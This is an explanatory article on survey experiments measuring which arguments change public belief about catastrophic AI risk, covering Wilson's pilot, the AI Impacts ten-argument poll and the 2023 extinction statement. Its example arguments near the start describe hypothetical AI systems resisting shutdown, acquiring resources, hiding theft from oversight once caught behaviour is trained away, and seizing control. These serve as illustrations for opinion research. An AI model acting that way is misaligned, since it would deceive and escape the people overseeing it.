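# Which arguments change what the public believes about catastrophic AI risk

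## Kinds of argument, and how their effect on opinion is measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. AI researchers, company leaders and campaigners have warned of it, and a small body of research now tests how their warnings affect the people who hear them. Most of this research concerns perceived risk, which is how likely or serious a person judges a danger to be when answering a survey. Some people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, a figure nicknamed P(doom).

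### Four kinds of argument

An argument from expert opinion holds that AI is dangerous because informed people say so, with or without a number. A short version: *More than a thousand technology leaders signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on large AI systems. If the people closest to the technology are frightened, everyone else should take the danger seriously.*

An instrumental-goal argument starts from what a machine would need in order to do its job. It holds that an AI with almost any final goal would have reason to seek power, resources and its own survival, much as people with very different ambitions all want money. *An AI with the task of designing a nuclear power plant would do better with more computing power, and it could not finish if someone switched it off. It would have a reason to get the first and prevent the second, without any malice or wish to live.*

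An analogy likens AI to something familiar. *An eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company has to hire an adult to run it, and cannot tell an honest candidate from a schemer. People who train an AI more capable than themselves are in the child's position.*

A scenario is a specific hypothetical course of events that ends in harm. *Companies hand their finances to AI systems and train away every theft they notice, until the systems steal only when nobody can catch them. By the time such systems also run armies and draft laws, no country can afford to turn them off.*

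These examples condense four texts that Noah Wilson showed to survey respondents in *Effective AI Outreach*. The full texts mix kinds of argument. Wilson's expert text also compares AI to climate change, the instrumental-goal text brings in King Midas and the genie in the lamp, and the scenario ends by describing civilisation as two advanced species, humans and AIs, with the AIs holding essentially all the power. Real messages often mix kinds of argument too. When a mixed message changes minds, an experimenter who tested only the whole message cannot tell which part was responsible.

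### What a survey can measure

A message can work by changing at least five things. The first is the probability people say they assign to a catastrophe. In an earlier US survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The answer format can also shift such figures. The second is concern, or how much the danger worries people. The third is salience, or how high the issue ranks among the things they care about. The fourth is support for a policy, such as safety standards for AI companies. The fifth is willingness to act, such as by signing a petition, donating or changing a vote.

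Salience can be low even where people find a danger plausible. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. When the polling firm YouGov offered a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities speculates that the idea may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly.

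A message can therefore change one outcome without changing another. For example, a nurse who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% might read that many researchers say 5%, find them credible, and adopt their number. If a pollster asked her the next day which issues will decide her vote, she might still name prices, housing and hospitals, as she would have the week before. The message would look effective in a study that measured only her estimate of the risk, but not in one that measured only her voting priorities.

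Surveys show the same pattern. Jamie Elsey and David Moss surveyed about 5,600 US adults for *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2025). Average agreement that AI poses significant danger was 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, yet 56% worried about AI "only a little bit" or "not at all". In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 61.2% supported research involving it. Getting people to act is harder still. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on AI campaigning, communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation.

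### American opinion in late 2026

Americans are already worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of random samples of US adults and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew Research Center's June survey (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 37% and 18% in 2021. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*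 (2026), 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% were content with the pace and 8% wanted it faster. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

All of these figures depend on how the question and its answers are worded. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and 37% chose it, which leaves fewer people at either end. Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that on some AI questions the percentage who choose "not sure" when they can is in the high teens to low twenties. Answers also depend on whose risk the question is about. Eom and colleagues found that 24.1% thought AI very or extremely risky for themselves, half the share who thought it was that risky for society.

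Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned", so the 73% figure doesn't measure anyone's P(doom). The question also doesn't distinguish between an AI acting on its own and a person misusing one. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater worry, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

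### Measuring the effect of a message

A poll measures opinion but doesn't show what caused it. To measure a message's effect, researchers run a survey experiment, in which they randomly choose which message each respondent sees. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment makes differences between the groups' answers reflect the messages, plus some random noise. One group, the control condition, gets no message or an irrelevant one. Its answers estimate what the other respondents would have said if they hadn't read their message.

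Suppose 1,000 people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10. The 500 who first read a warning average 6.2, and the 500 who read about gardening average 5.7. Whether half a point is a lot depends on how much people differ from one another anyway, so researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread. If it is 2.5 points, then

effect size = (6.2 − 5.7) / 2.5 = 0.2 standard deviations.

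If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations means that a random reader of the warning will report more concern than a random reader of the gardening text roughly 56% of the time. National opinion also moves slowly. Elsey and Moss estimated a 57% to 59% chance that an American in 2025 would report more worry about AI than one in 2023, which converts to between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. A text with an effect of 0.2 would therefore raise concern by well over half as much as those two years did, at least for the few minutes until the survey ended.

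Larger groups make such an estimate more reliable. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.12 standard deviations. With 25 in each, it is about ±0.55, which is larger than any effect of ordinary size.

Some studies have no control condition and instead ask the same people the same question before and after the message. Each person serves as their own baseline, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. But the effects of anything else that happened in between are attributed to the message, and respondents may remember their first answer and stick to it. Researchers can also combine the two designs by assigning people to groups at random and asking every group the question twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended in 2021 that experimenters do so whenever possible, having found little sign that asking twice distorts the result. *Repeated measure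 designs in survey experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of people fairly experienced at taking surveys. That dispute concerns experiments with a control group; before-and-after studies without one have the larger problem that they can't show how opinions would have changed without the message.

Both designs are open to demand effects, where respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and supply it. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which tested for them in studies with more than 12,000 participants, likewise argues that several features of online survey experiments make them robust to these effects. This reassurance depends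 largely on good design, however. Respondents can guess the researcher's aim much more easily when they are asked whether a warning they just read worked than when they see one message and then answer a neutral question.

### Self-rated change: Wilson's pilot

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 people in the United States to read one of the four texts described above. Eighty came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 20 were friends and family. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI (27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more), while 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Four in five had also become more supportive of federal regulation. The exercise took three minutes on average, including answering the questions and entering payment details. Wilson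 concludes that public concern is "highly tractable".

The design cannot support that conclusion. Everyone read a warning, so there was no control group, and nobody reported their level of concern beforehand. Wilson asked whether the reading had affected their concern and offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". The 79% is the share of people who said, right after reading a warning, that it had affected their concern.

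People are poor judges of that. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, checked self-rated change against proper experiments and found that respondents often report what their attitude is when the question is how it changed. One test concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked what the accusation did to their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to vote for Cornish, while most Republicans said it made no difference. The experiment, which compared people who had read about the accusation with people who had not, gave the reverse. Democrats barely moved, since few would have voted for Cornish in any case, and Republican support fell by two points on a seven-point scale. Over ten such pieces of information and both parties, self-rated change pointed in the opposite direction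 to the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. (A later note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, corrects two misstated numbers in the paper and leaves its conclusions standing.)

People who were already alarmed about AI before taking Wilson's survey could tick "much more concerned" just to express that alarm. In a country where most people are already concerned, a text could get many such answers without changing anyone's mind.

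The comparison between the four texts is sounder in principle, because readers were assigned to them at random. The scenario came first, with an average rating of 1.88 on a scale where 1 meant slightly more concerned and 2 moderately more concerned. The expert text scored 1.52, the analogy 1.36 and the instrumental-goal text 1.24. With 25 readers per text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The scenario group also spent the longest on the survey, over four minutes compared with a little over a minute and a half for the expert group. In addition, a single text is thin evidence about a whole kind of argument. Wilson also reports an effect size for concern (Cohen's f = 0.228) and interprets it as a moderate impact of the material. But f measures how far the four groups' averages are from one another, so it can't show how reading any of the texts compares with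 reading none.

The pilot's ranking of the texts is only a hint about which comparison to run next. Wilson also treats it that way and calls for larger studies.

### Backfire and dismissal

A message can backfire or be dismissed, and these two failures are easy to confuse. It backfires if it leaves perceived risk lower than it would have been without the message. In the gardening example, people who read the warning would average 5.2 while the control group averaged 5.7. If people instead dismissed the warning, by rejecting or ignoring it, their perceived risk would not change and both groups would average 5.7.

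Wilson heard two typical reasons for dismissing the warning in conversations with friends and relatives. One is that every new technology brings predictions of disaster, which never come true. The other is that AI is just a machine, with no desires that could turn it against anyone. A listener who answers this way has dismissed the warning, but there is no reason to think they worry less than they did before hearing it.

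A message can backfire, lowering perceived risk, even when the listener believes it. Someone who puts the risk at 15% may hear that experts say 5%, trust them, and lower their own estimate. This is a case of anchoring, in which a stated number pulls a person's estimate toward it.

Detecting a backfire takes a control group. Without one, the 2% of Wilson's readers who called themselves less concerned do not establish a backfire, just as the 79% do not establish persuasion. Backfire claims in general also call for caution. Graham and Coppock cite research suggesting that different types of people mostly shift their beliefs in the same direction when given the same persuasive evidence.

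It is harder to show that people dismissed an argument, because average opinion can stay the same for other reasons. Some respondents may have become more worried and others less, by amounts that cancel out. Many may have heard the argument before, so any effect it had on them came before the study. The study may also have been too small. With 25 people in each group, a message with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would usually be indistinguishable from one that everybody ignored.

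## Ten arguments compared: the AI Impacts poll of 2024

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace and Young (2024) surveyed about 570 Americans, asking for their P(doom) before and after each person read one text. Wilson had only asked readers whether their concern had changed. In Grace and Young's main round, the text was either one of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity or a control text about music. Most people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points among those who read an argument about AI risk.

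Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. She and Nathan Young first wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. The first answers confused them so much that they ran four rounds. They describe the poll as small and scrappy, and say they did no careful analysis or error checking.

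### How the poll worked

The main round had 500 participants, and the other three had about 70 between them. Grace and Young recruited people through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. As far as Grace could remember, they only required that participants be in America, so the sample doesn't represent the American public.

Participants first judged how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button showing a range. After reading their text, they said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling they found it from 1 to 5. Then they estimated the probability again and could add comments.

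This design combines a repeated question with a control group, although Grace and Young don't describe how they assigned the texts. Participants could also easily guess the purpose. But the control text had the same introduction as the others, announcing an argument that AI "might threaten humanity", so any wish to please the researchers should have affected the control group too.

### The ten arguments

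AI Impacts published the arguments three weeks before the poll's results, in Grace and Young's (2024) post *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Each argument has two to four numbered steps, followed by one to three objections.

| Argument | In one line | An objection from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare, and those systems will gain control of the future. | The same reasoning seems to apply to corporations. |
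| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI that outdoes them at both will dominate humans. | Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will become so much better at making decisions that people will hand most decisions over to it. | People already use software far superior to them without losing power. |
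| Loss of control via speed | AI will make events move too fast for people to steer them. | AI may also speed up the ways in which people take part. |
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create the future they want, which others would find catastrophic. | This is true of anything that gives people power. |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands. | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon. |
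| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, so a powerful one could do enormous unintended harm. | People have long used biological products without fully understanding them. |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can produce outcomes that nobody wants. | AI's effect on most competitive situations is unclear. |
| Large impacts | AI will change society enormously, and enormous changes tend to bring large risks. | Electricity has large impacts too, and nobody calls its producers an existential risk. |
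| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge often give a substantial chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, such as 5%. | None of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. |

The list covers three of the four kinds of argument in the previous section. It includes expert opinion, and its second-species argument is an analogy. The argument about competent non-aligned agents is the closest to an instrumental-goal argument, but it omits the step in which an AI seeks power because power would help with almost any goal. None of the ten is a scenario or mentions a specific company, victim or date, so the poll can't show how a story would have done against an abstract argument.

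One commenter on the poll thought this abstraction might have weakened all the arguments, since a claim without a concrete example can seem unfinished. The consultancy Engagious later reported a similar problem in focus groups, where first-round participants saw warnings about future problems as speculation (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). For the second round, it replaced references to the company leaders Musk, Altman and Amodei with a simple account of a real incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It reports that this account had a sizable persuasive effect and horrified many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident. Engagious also rewrote its messages between rounds, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement.

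The ten arguments also overlap. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki page cited in the poll's write-up, cautions that some of them describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms. The page illustrates the inferiority argument with the child king Henry VI, whose advisers were far more competent than he was. Two of the other arguments could describe an AI in the advisers' position equally well, one as a competent agent with its own goals and the other as a member of a second species. If one of these three arguments changed people's views more than another, the reason could as easily be the wording as the idea.

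### How many people moved

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their P(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The share who raised it is far smaller than the 79% of Wilson's readers who said they had become more concerned. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wilson asked about concern rather than probability. But Graham and Coppock's work would lead us to expect a large gap between self-rated and measured change.

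The 65% who gave the same answer twice may still have been influenced by what they read. A person who used the buttons, for example, picked a range and could become noticeably more worried without leaving it.

In a sample of 500, the percentages correspond to about 100 people who raised their answers and 75 who lowered them. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.06). This is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold. The test also leaves out the comparison with the music text, so it doesn't show that the arguments caused the rise.

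### What the starting numbers mean

Before reading any of the arguments, participants' estimates of P(doom) had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. The average is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The median is close to the 15% that Rethink Priorities found when it asked about extinction by 2100.

A commenter on Grace and Young's post doubted that these numbers were real beliefs, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. More recent polling gives this doubt some support. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters surveyed named AI as one of their two most important issues. People may give a high number because the danger seems easy to imagine,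 without ever having based a decision on that number. If so, their second answer may differ from their first because they have thought about the question for the first time, regardless of what they read in between.

Another reader objected to the wording, saying that many things could count as "substantially disempowered" without being especially bad, let alone as bad as extinction. Someone who expects AI to leave ordinary people with less say over their working lives might answer 60% while considering extinction almost impossible. If an argument moved them to 70%, nobody could tell whether it had raised their estimate of extinction or of the milder outcome.

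The question also sets no date and doesn't define "very advanced" AI. Someone who thinks such systems are centuries away can give a high probability without feeling alarmed. One commenter suggested specifying how powerful the AI is and by when it arrives. The commenter thought many unworried people would worry much more if they expected powerful AI soon.

### The ranking

Grace and Young ranked the texts by how far they moved P(doom). Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed ranked highest, which they describe as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about dangerous new agents (second species, competent non-aligned agents and inferiority) ranked next, followed by black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the music text. Expert opinion ranked last, perhaps because its example figure of 5% was lower than many participants'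 own estimates.

The division between human and machine arguments is loose. The speed argument concerns changes that AI brings about, and in the inferiority argument people choose to hand over their decisions. Swapping those two between the groups would be just as defensible, and the human arguments would then no longer hold all of the top places. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that the public fears people with powerful tools more than machines with goals of their own, though that conclusion would fit Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

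A larger problem is the size of the groups. Dividing 500 people among eleven texts leaves about 45 readers for each. Assume that the changes in individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far a group's average is likely to stray by chance, is then

standard error = 15 / √45 ≈ 2.2 points.

This is larger than the average effect of 1.3 points. Grace and Young would have needed a gap of about 6 points between two arguments to be reasonably sure that one had a larger effect than the other. Even if all eleven texts had the same effect, chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 points between the largest and smallest measured effects.

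The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption, but the published results make it plausible. The share of people who moved up exceeded the share who moved down by 5 percentage points, and the average rise was 1.3 points. If upward and downward moves were equally large, each must have been about 26 points. With 35% of people moving that far, the standard deviation is roughly 15. Upward moves may instead have been larger than downward ones. Rises of 14 points and falls of 10, for example, would also give an average rise of 1.3, but a standard deviation of only about 7. The standard error for each argument would then be 1.1 points, and two arguments would still have to differ by about 3 points, more than twice the average effect, to be distinguishable.

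Some evidence suggests that the order isn't pure noise. Grace and Young considered black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics the weakest of the real arguments, and all three finished in the bottom four. If the order of the ten were random, three arguments picked in advance would have only about a 1 in 30 chance of all landing there. But Grace and Young published their opinion of the arguments together with the results, so they may have seen the pattern only after looking at the ranking. At most, the poll supports the conclusion that the vaguest arguments probably did worse than the others. It can't establish which argument is best, and it can't show that expert opinion is the worst, since one argument would have come last even in a random order.

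### The music text

The control text claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, yet it got a higher rating for being compelling than eight of the ten arguments that AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Two of those ten arguments also did worse than the control at raising P(doom).

Grace and Young saw this as evidence against the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell the difference. A commenter suggested, more charitably, that people answered the question literally. The music text is a good argument for its own claim, so someone who has heard a convincing AI-generated song could rate the text 4 out of 5 without becoming any more afraid of extinction.

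The ratings were also close together, with all eleven texts averaging between 2 and 3. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is plausible on a five-point scale, two texts would have to differ by about half a point for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Ranking third therefore means little, but a text with no bearing on the danger still scored about as well as texts written to explain it.

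Individual participants' ratings also did not always match their changes in probability. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their P(doom) from 26% to 0%, commenting that most people expect the technology to turn out well. Grace and Young found many such combinations hard to understand. Across the arguments, ratings were only loosely related to changes in probability. A campaigner who chose messages by asking people how compelling they found them could therefore choose one that leaves perceived risk unchanged.

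Only about 45 people read the music text, so it was also a weak control. Under the same assumption about spread, the control group's average change is uncertain by more than 4 points in either direction, which is too imprecise to reliably detect a real effect of 1.3 points. Grace and Young would have learned more about whether arguments have any effect if they had given the music text to a much larger share of participants.

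### When objections came attached

In the first round, many more people lowered their P(doom) than raised it, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young came to suspect that the cause was the objections, which in that round appeared under each argument, as they do in the published list. When they cut the objections for the second and fourth rounds, probabilities rose overall. Of the 40 people who saw objections, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged.

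If both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1% of the time. Among people who changed their answer, 25% of those who had seen objections went up, compared with about 57% in the main round, where people had not seen them. If the objections made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 0.2% of the time. This makes the reversal the firmest result in the poll, although it rests on the fewest people. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to see objections. The two groups took part in different rounds, which may have differed in other ways, including how participants entered their answers.

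The result looks like a backfire, but these respondents had also read objections to the warning, and those objections may have caused the whole effect. Testing this would require two more groups, one that reads only the warning and one that reads only the objections.

Respondents read the objections last, with no replies to them. A commenter on Grace and Young's post proposed adding a reply after each objection. The commenter admitted that this might just reverse the effect again, but said it might instead cancel the influence of merely seeing an objection and leave the effect of the argument itself. Another reader found the listed objections consistently weak. If that is right, the strength of the objections may have mattered less than their presence. Warnings about AI often reach the public with an objection attached, for example when a news article follows a warning with a sceptic's reply.

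### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

How people entered their answers affected both their starting probabilities and how much they changed them. People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower starting probabilities than people who typed into a blank text box. The buttons included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", and Grace and Young think seeing these options made a low answer feel more acceptable. Without such options, a person who has never thought about the question may just type a round number.

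People with sliders changed their answers most often, in both directions. Some of this movement was probably accidental, because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice without remembering the number. These errors can also raise the average slightly. Someone who starts at 2% can miss by 10 points upward but by only 2 downward, and the median was 11%, so many participants started near the bottom of the scale.

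Buttons, by contrast, hide small changes within a range and exaggerate those that cross a boundary. To calculate averages, Grace and Young converted each range into something like its geometric mean, so "5–25%" becomes √(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2% and "1–5%" becomes about 2.2%. A person whose real estimate fell from 6% to 4% would therefore be recorded as dropping 9 points. The overall starting median of 11% almost exactly matches the converted value of the "5–25%" button, so it may partly be a product of the conversion. Grace and Young were surprised that people with buttons moved about as often as people with text boxes, since moving between such wide ranges should take a bigger change of mind.

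Percentage points are an awkward unit for measuring changes in belief. Suppose an argument persuades three people to double the odds they give to catastrophe. The one who started at 50% rises 17 points to 67%, the one who started at 11% rises about 9 points, and the one who started at 1% rises only 1 point. The argument was equally strong for all three, but the first person accounts for most of the average change in percentage points. An argument could therefore gain or lose several places in the ranking because more or fewer of its readers started near 50%.

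A commenter who knew the psychology of reasoning doubted that people should answer in probabilities. Some people who are told that a group is 70% engineers and 30% lawyers still say that a person picked at random is equally likely to be either. The commenter suggested a scale from 0 to 10 with a description at each end. That would probably be easier to answer, but it wouldn't produce a P(doom) to compare with other surveys.

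### What a replication would need

Grace and Young shared the individual responses and invited others to analyse them or to run more careful surveys. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis or a replication. Earlier research had also not established which safety arguments and scenarios AI experts find most plausible, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of such experts. The paper also describes about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted in 2022, in which machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by their peers to more philosophical texts. A ranking of arguments that held for the public might therefore not hold for these researchers.

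A repeat of the poll would need many more readers to detect small differences between arguments. If individual changes again had a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point difference between two arguments would require about 2,100 readers for each, or around 23,000 for all eleven texts. Even with a standard deviation of 7 points, it would require about 450 readers per text, ten times as many as Grace and Young had.

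## Expert opinion: the 2023 extinction statement and the 5% figure

The best-known argument from expert opinion about AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The statement gave no probability and did not explain how AI might kill anyone. Apart from the comparison, it offered doubtful readers only the names of its signatories.

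More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, "but notably not Meta", according to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. The signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include people from outside the field, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the gravest risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

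### Who agreed

Within days, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults about the statement and adjusted the results to match the national population. It estimated that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The split was nearly the same, 58% to 22%, when the question asked whether people supported the statement instead of whether they agreed with it. In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about the same wording in a poll commissioned by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, and 70% agreed (AIPI, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*).

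Harvard students were less likely to agree with the statement. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of 273 undergraduates agreed. Age may partly explain this, since Rethink Priorities also found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, though a majority of them still agreed. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than those who hadn't (p = 0.005). The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to sign up.

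None of these surveys shows that the statement changed anyone's mind. Nobody recorded what respondents thought beforehand or compared people who saw the signatories' names with people who saw only the statement.

The statement also makes a claim about priorities rather than likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably agree with it, because a 1% chance of losing everyone is worth a great deal of effort to avoid. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 1% was the most common estimate. The 59% figure therefore doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. It also doesn't measure support for any particular law. Rethink Priorities warns that people who endorse the statement may resist specific policies, and that people who reject it may still favour some of them.

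Rethink Priorities had also asked about worry in April, before the statement came out. An estimated 71% of Americans then worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or less, compared with 68% in June. A randomly chosen American in June had about a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April. This converts to an effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations, and the uncertainty range includes no change. National worry therefore didn't visibly jump after the statement's release, even though well-known people had signed it. This is weak evidence about how the statement affects people who read it, because many respondents may never have heard of it.

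Even fewer people saw AI risk as a top concern. In a 2023 review of American polls, AI Impacts reported that most people agreed with the extinction statement, but fewer than 1% called AI the most important political issue. Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words. Of the 134 answers they sorted, 44 were about job loss and 9 about extinction.

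### Why people disagreed

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories. One explanation could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | A typical answer, in paraphrase |
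|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | AI isn't as bad as nuclear war. |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The risk is overblown, and governments misusing AI are a bigger danger. |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably. |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | It only does what people program it to do. |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace it. |
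| AI is incapable of such harm | 5% | It has no consciousness or emotions. |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films. |

The most common objection was to grouping AI with risks such as nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions can still disagree with the statement because they think nuclear war is more dangerous. About 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed, flatly denied that AI would cause extinction, and some of them still wanted AI watched carefully. The 26% who disagreed in the national poll therefore probably include many people who take the danger from AI seriously.

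Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI to nuclear war may provoke a backlash, but says its data can't establish this. Respondents may have rejected ranking AI alongside nuclear war without becoming less worried about AI. An experiment would settle the question by showing some people the whole statement and others only the first half, which omits the comparison, then asking both groups the same question about risk. The comparison may also help by making clear that "risk" here means mass death, not unemployment.

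Other risks still compete with AI for attention. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked American adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Among people who disagreed with the 2023 statement, 43.3% of those younger than the median age cited other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. Rethink Priorities found this difference in an exploratory analysis and calls for confirmation in a larger sample.

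Many respondents who answered "not yet" reasoned that because AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. That follows only if AI will remain incapable for a long time, or if people could fix the problem quickly once it appeared. A list of signatures contains no argument on either point, and no answer to the respondent who asked why someone couldn't simply switch a dangerous machine off. These answers date from 2023, and people who judged AI by Siri then may judge it differently now.

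All of this assumes that people know why they disagree. The reasons they give are self-reports, like the ratings Wilson's readers gave of their own change of mind, and respondents may have made them up afterwards. If so, answering an objection might not change what they believe.

### How an expert figure can lower belief

An expert estimate of the risk can be lower than the audience's own, a problem the 2023 statement avoided by giving no number. Expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts poll, perhaps because its example figure of 5% was well below the 24% that participants had estimated on average beforehand.

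Suppose a reader moves a quarter of the way from their own estimate toward the experts':

new estimate = old estimate + ¼ × (expert figure − old estimate)

If every reader moves a quarter of the way toward 5%, a reader at 24% falls to about 19% and a reader at 1% rises to 2%. If the group's average starts at 24%, it falls by 4.75 points, even though everyone who started below 5% has become more worried.

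Such a shift could come from anchoring, which in the narrow psychological sense happens even when the number is irrelevant, or from readers learning something from the number. A person who has never studied AI and trusts the researchers has good reason to lower an estimate of 24%.

People also hold their own estimates loosely, which would make those estimates easy to shift. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, which offered verbal categories, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when respondents had to give a percentage, only about 13% said zero and the median was 15%. The two questions may have differed in more than their answer format, but few people can have had a firm number in mind.

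The poll's result is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. With about 45 readers and the standard deviation of 15 points assumed earlier, a true fall of 4.75 points would be only just distinguishable from chance.

A reader of the forum LessWrong, where many people follow AI closely, offered a different explanation. When Grace and Young posted their list of arguments there, readers again found expert opinion the least compelling. One was surprised and asked why, and another replied that AI experts had a terrible record, having mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI, and that their forecasts moved by 20 years with slight changes in wording. Someone who dismissed the experts altogether for this reason would not change their P(doom) in response to expert opinion.

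### Which number, and how to test it

The 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It used three wordings of a question about extinction or similar disempowerment, each put to different participants. On the simplest wording, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. A reader whose own estimate is 11%, the median in the AI Impacts poll, would be above the researchers' median and below their mean.

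Individual experts' estimates differ far more. Hinton has said the existential threat is "more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of a book that argues for halting AI development. Estimates also depend on which outcome experts are asked about. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But their definition of a catastrophe included anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on a comparable scale.

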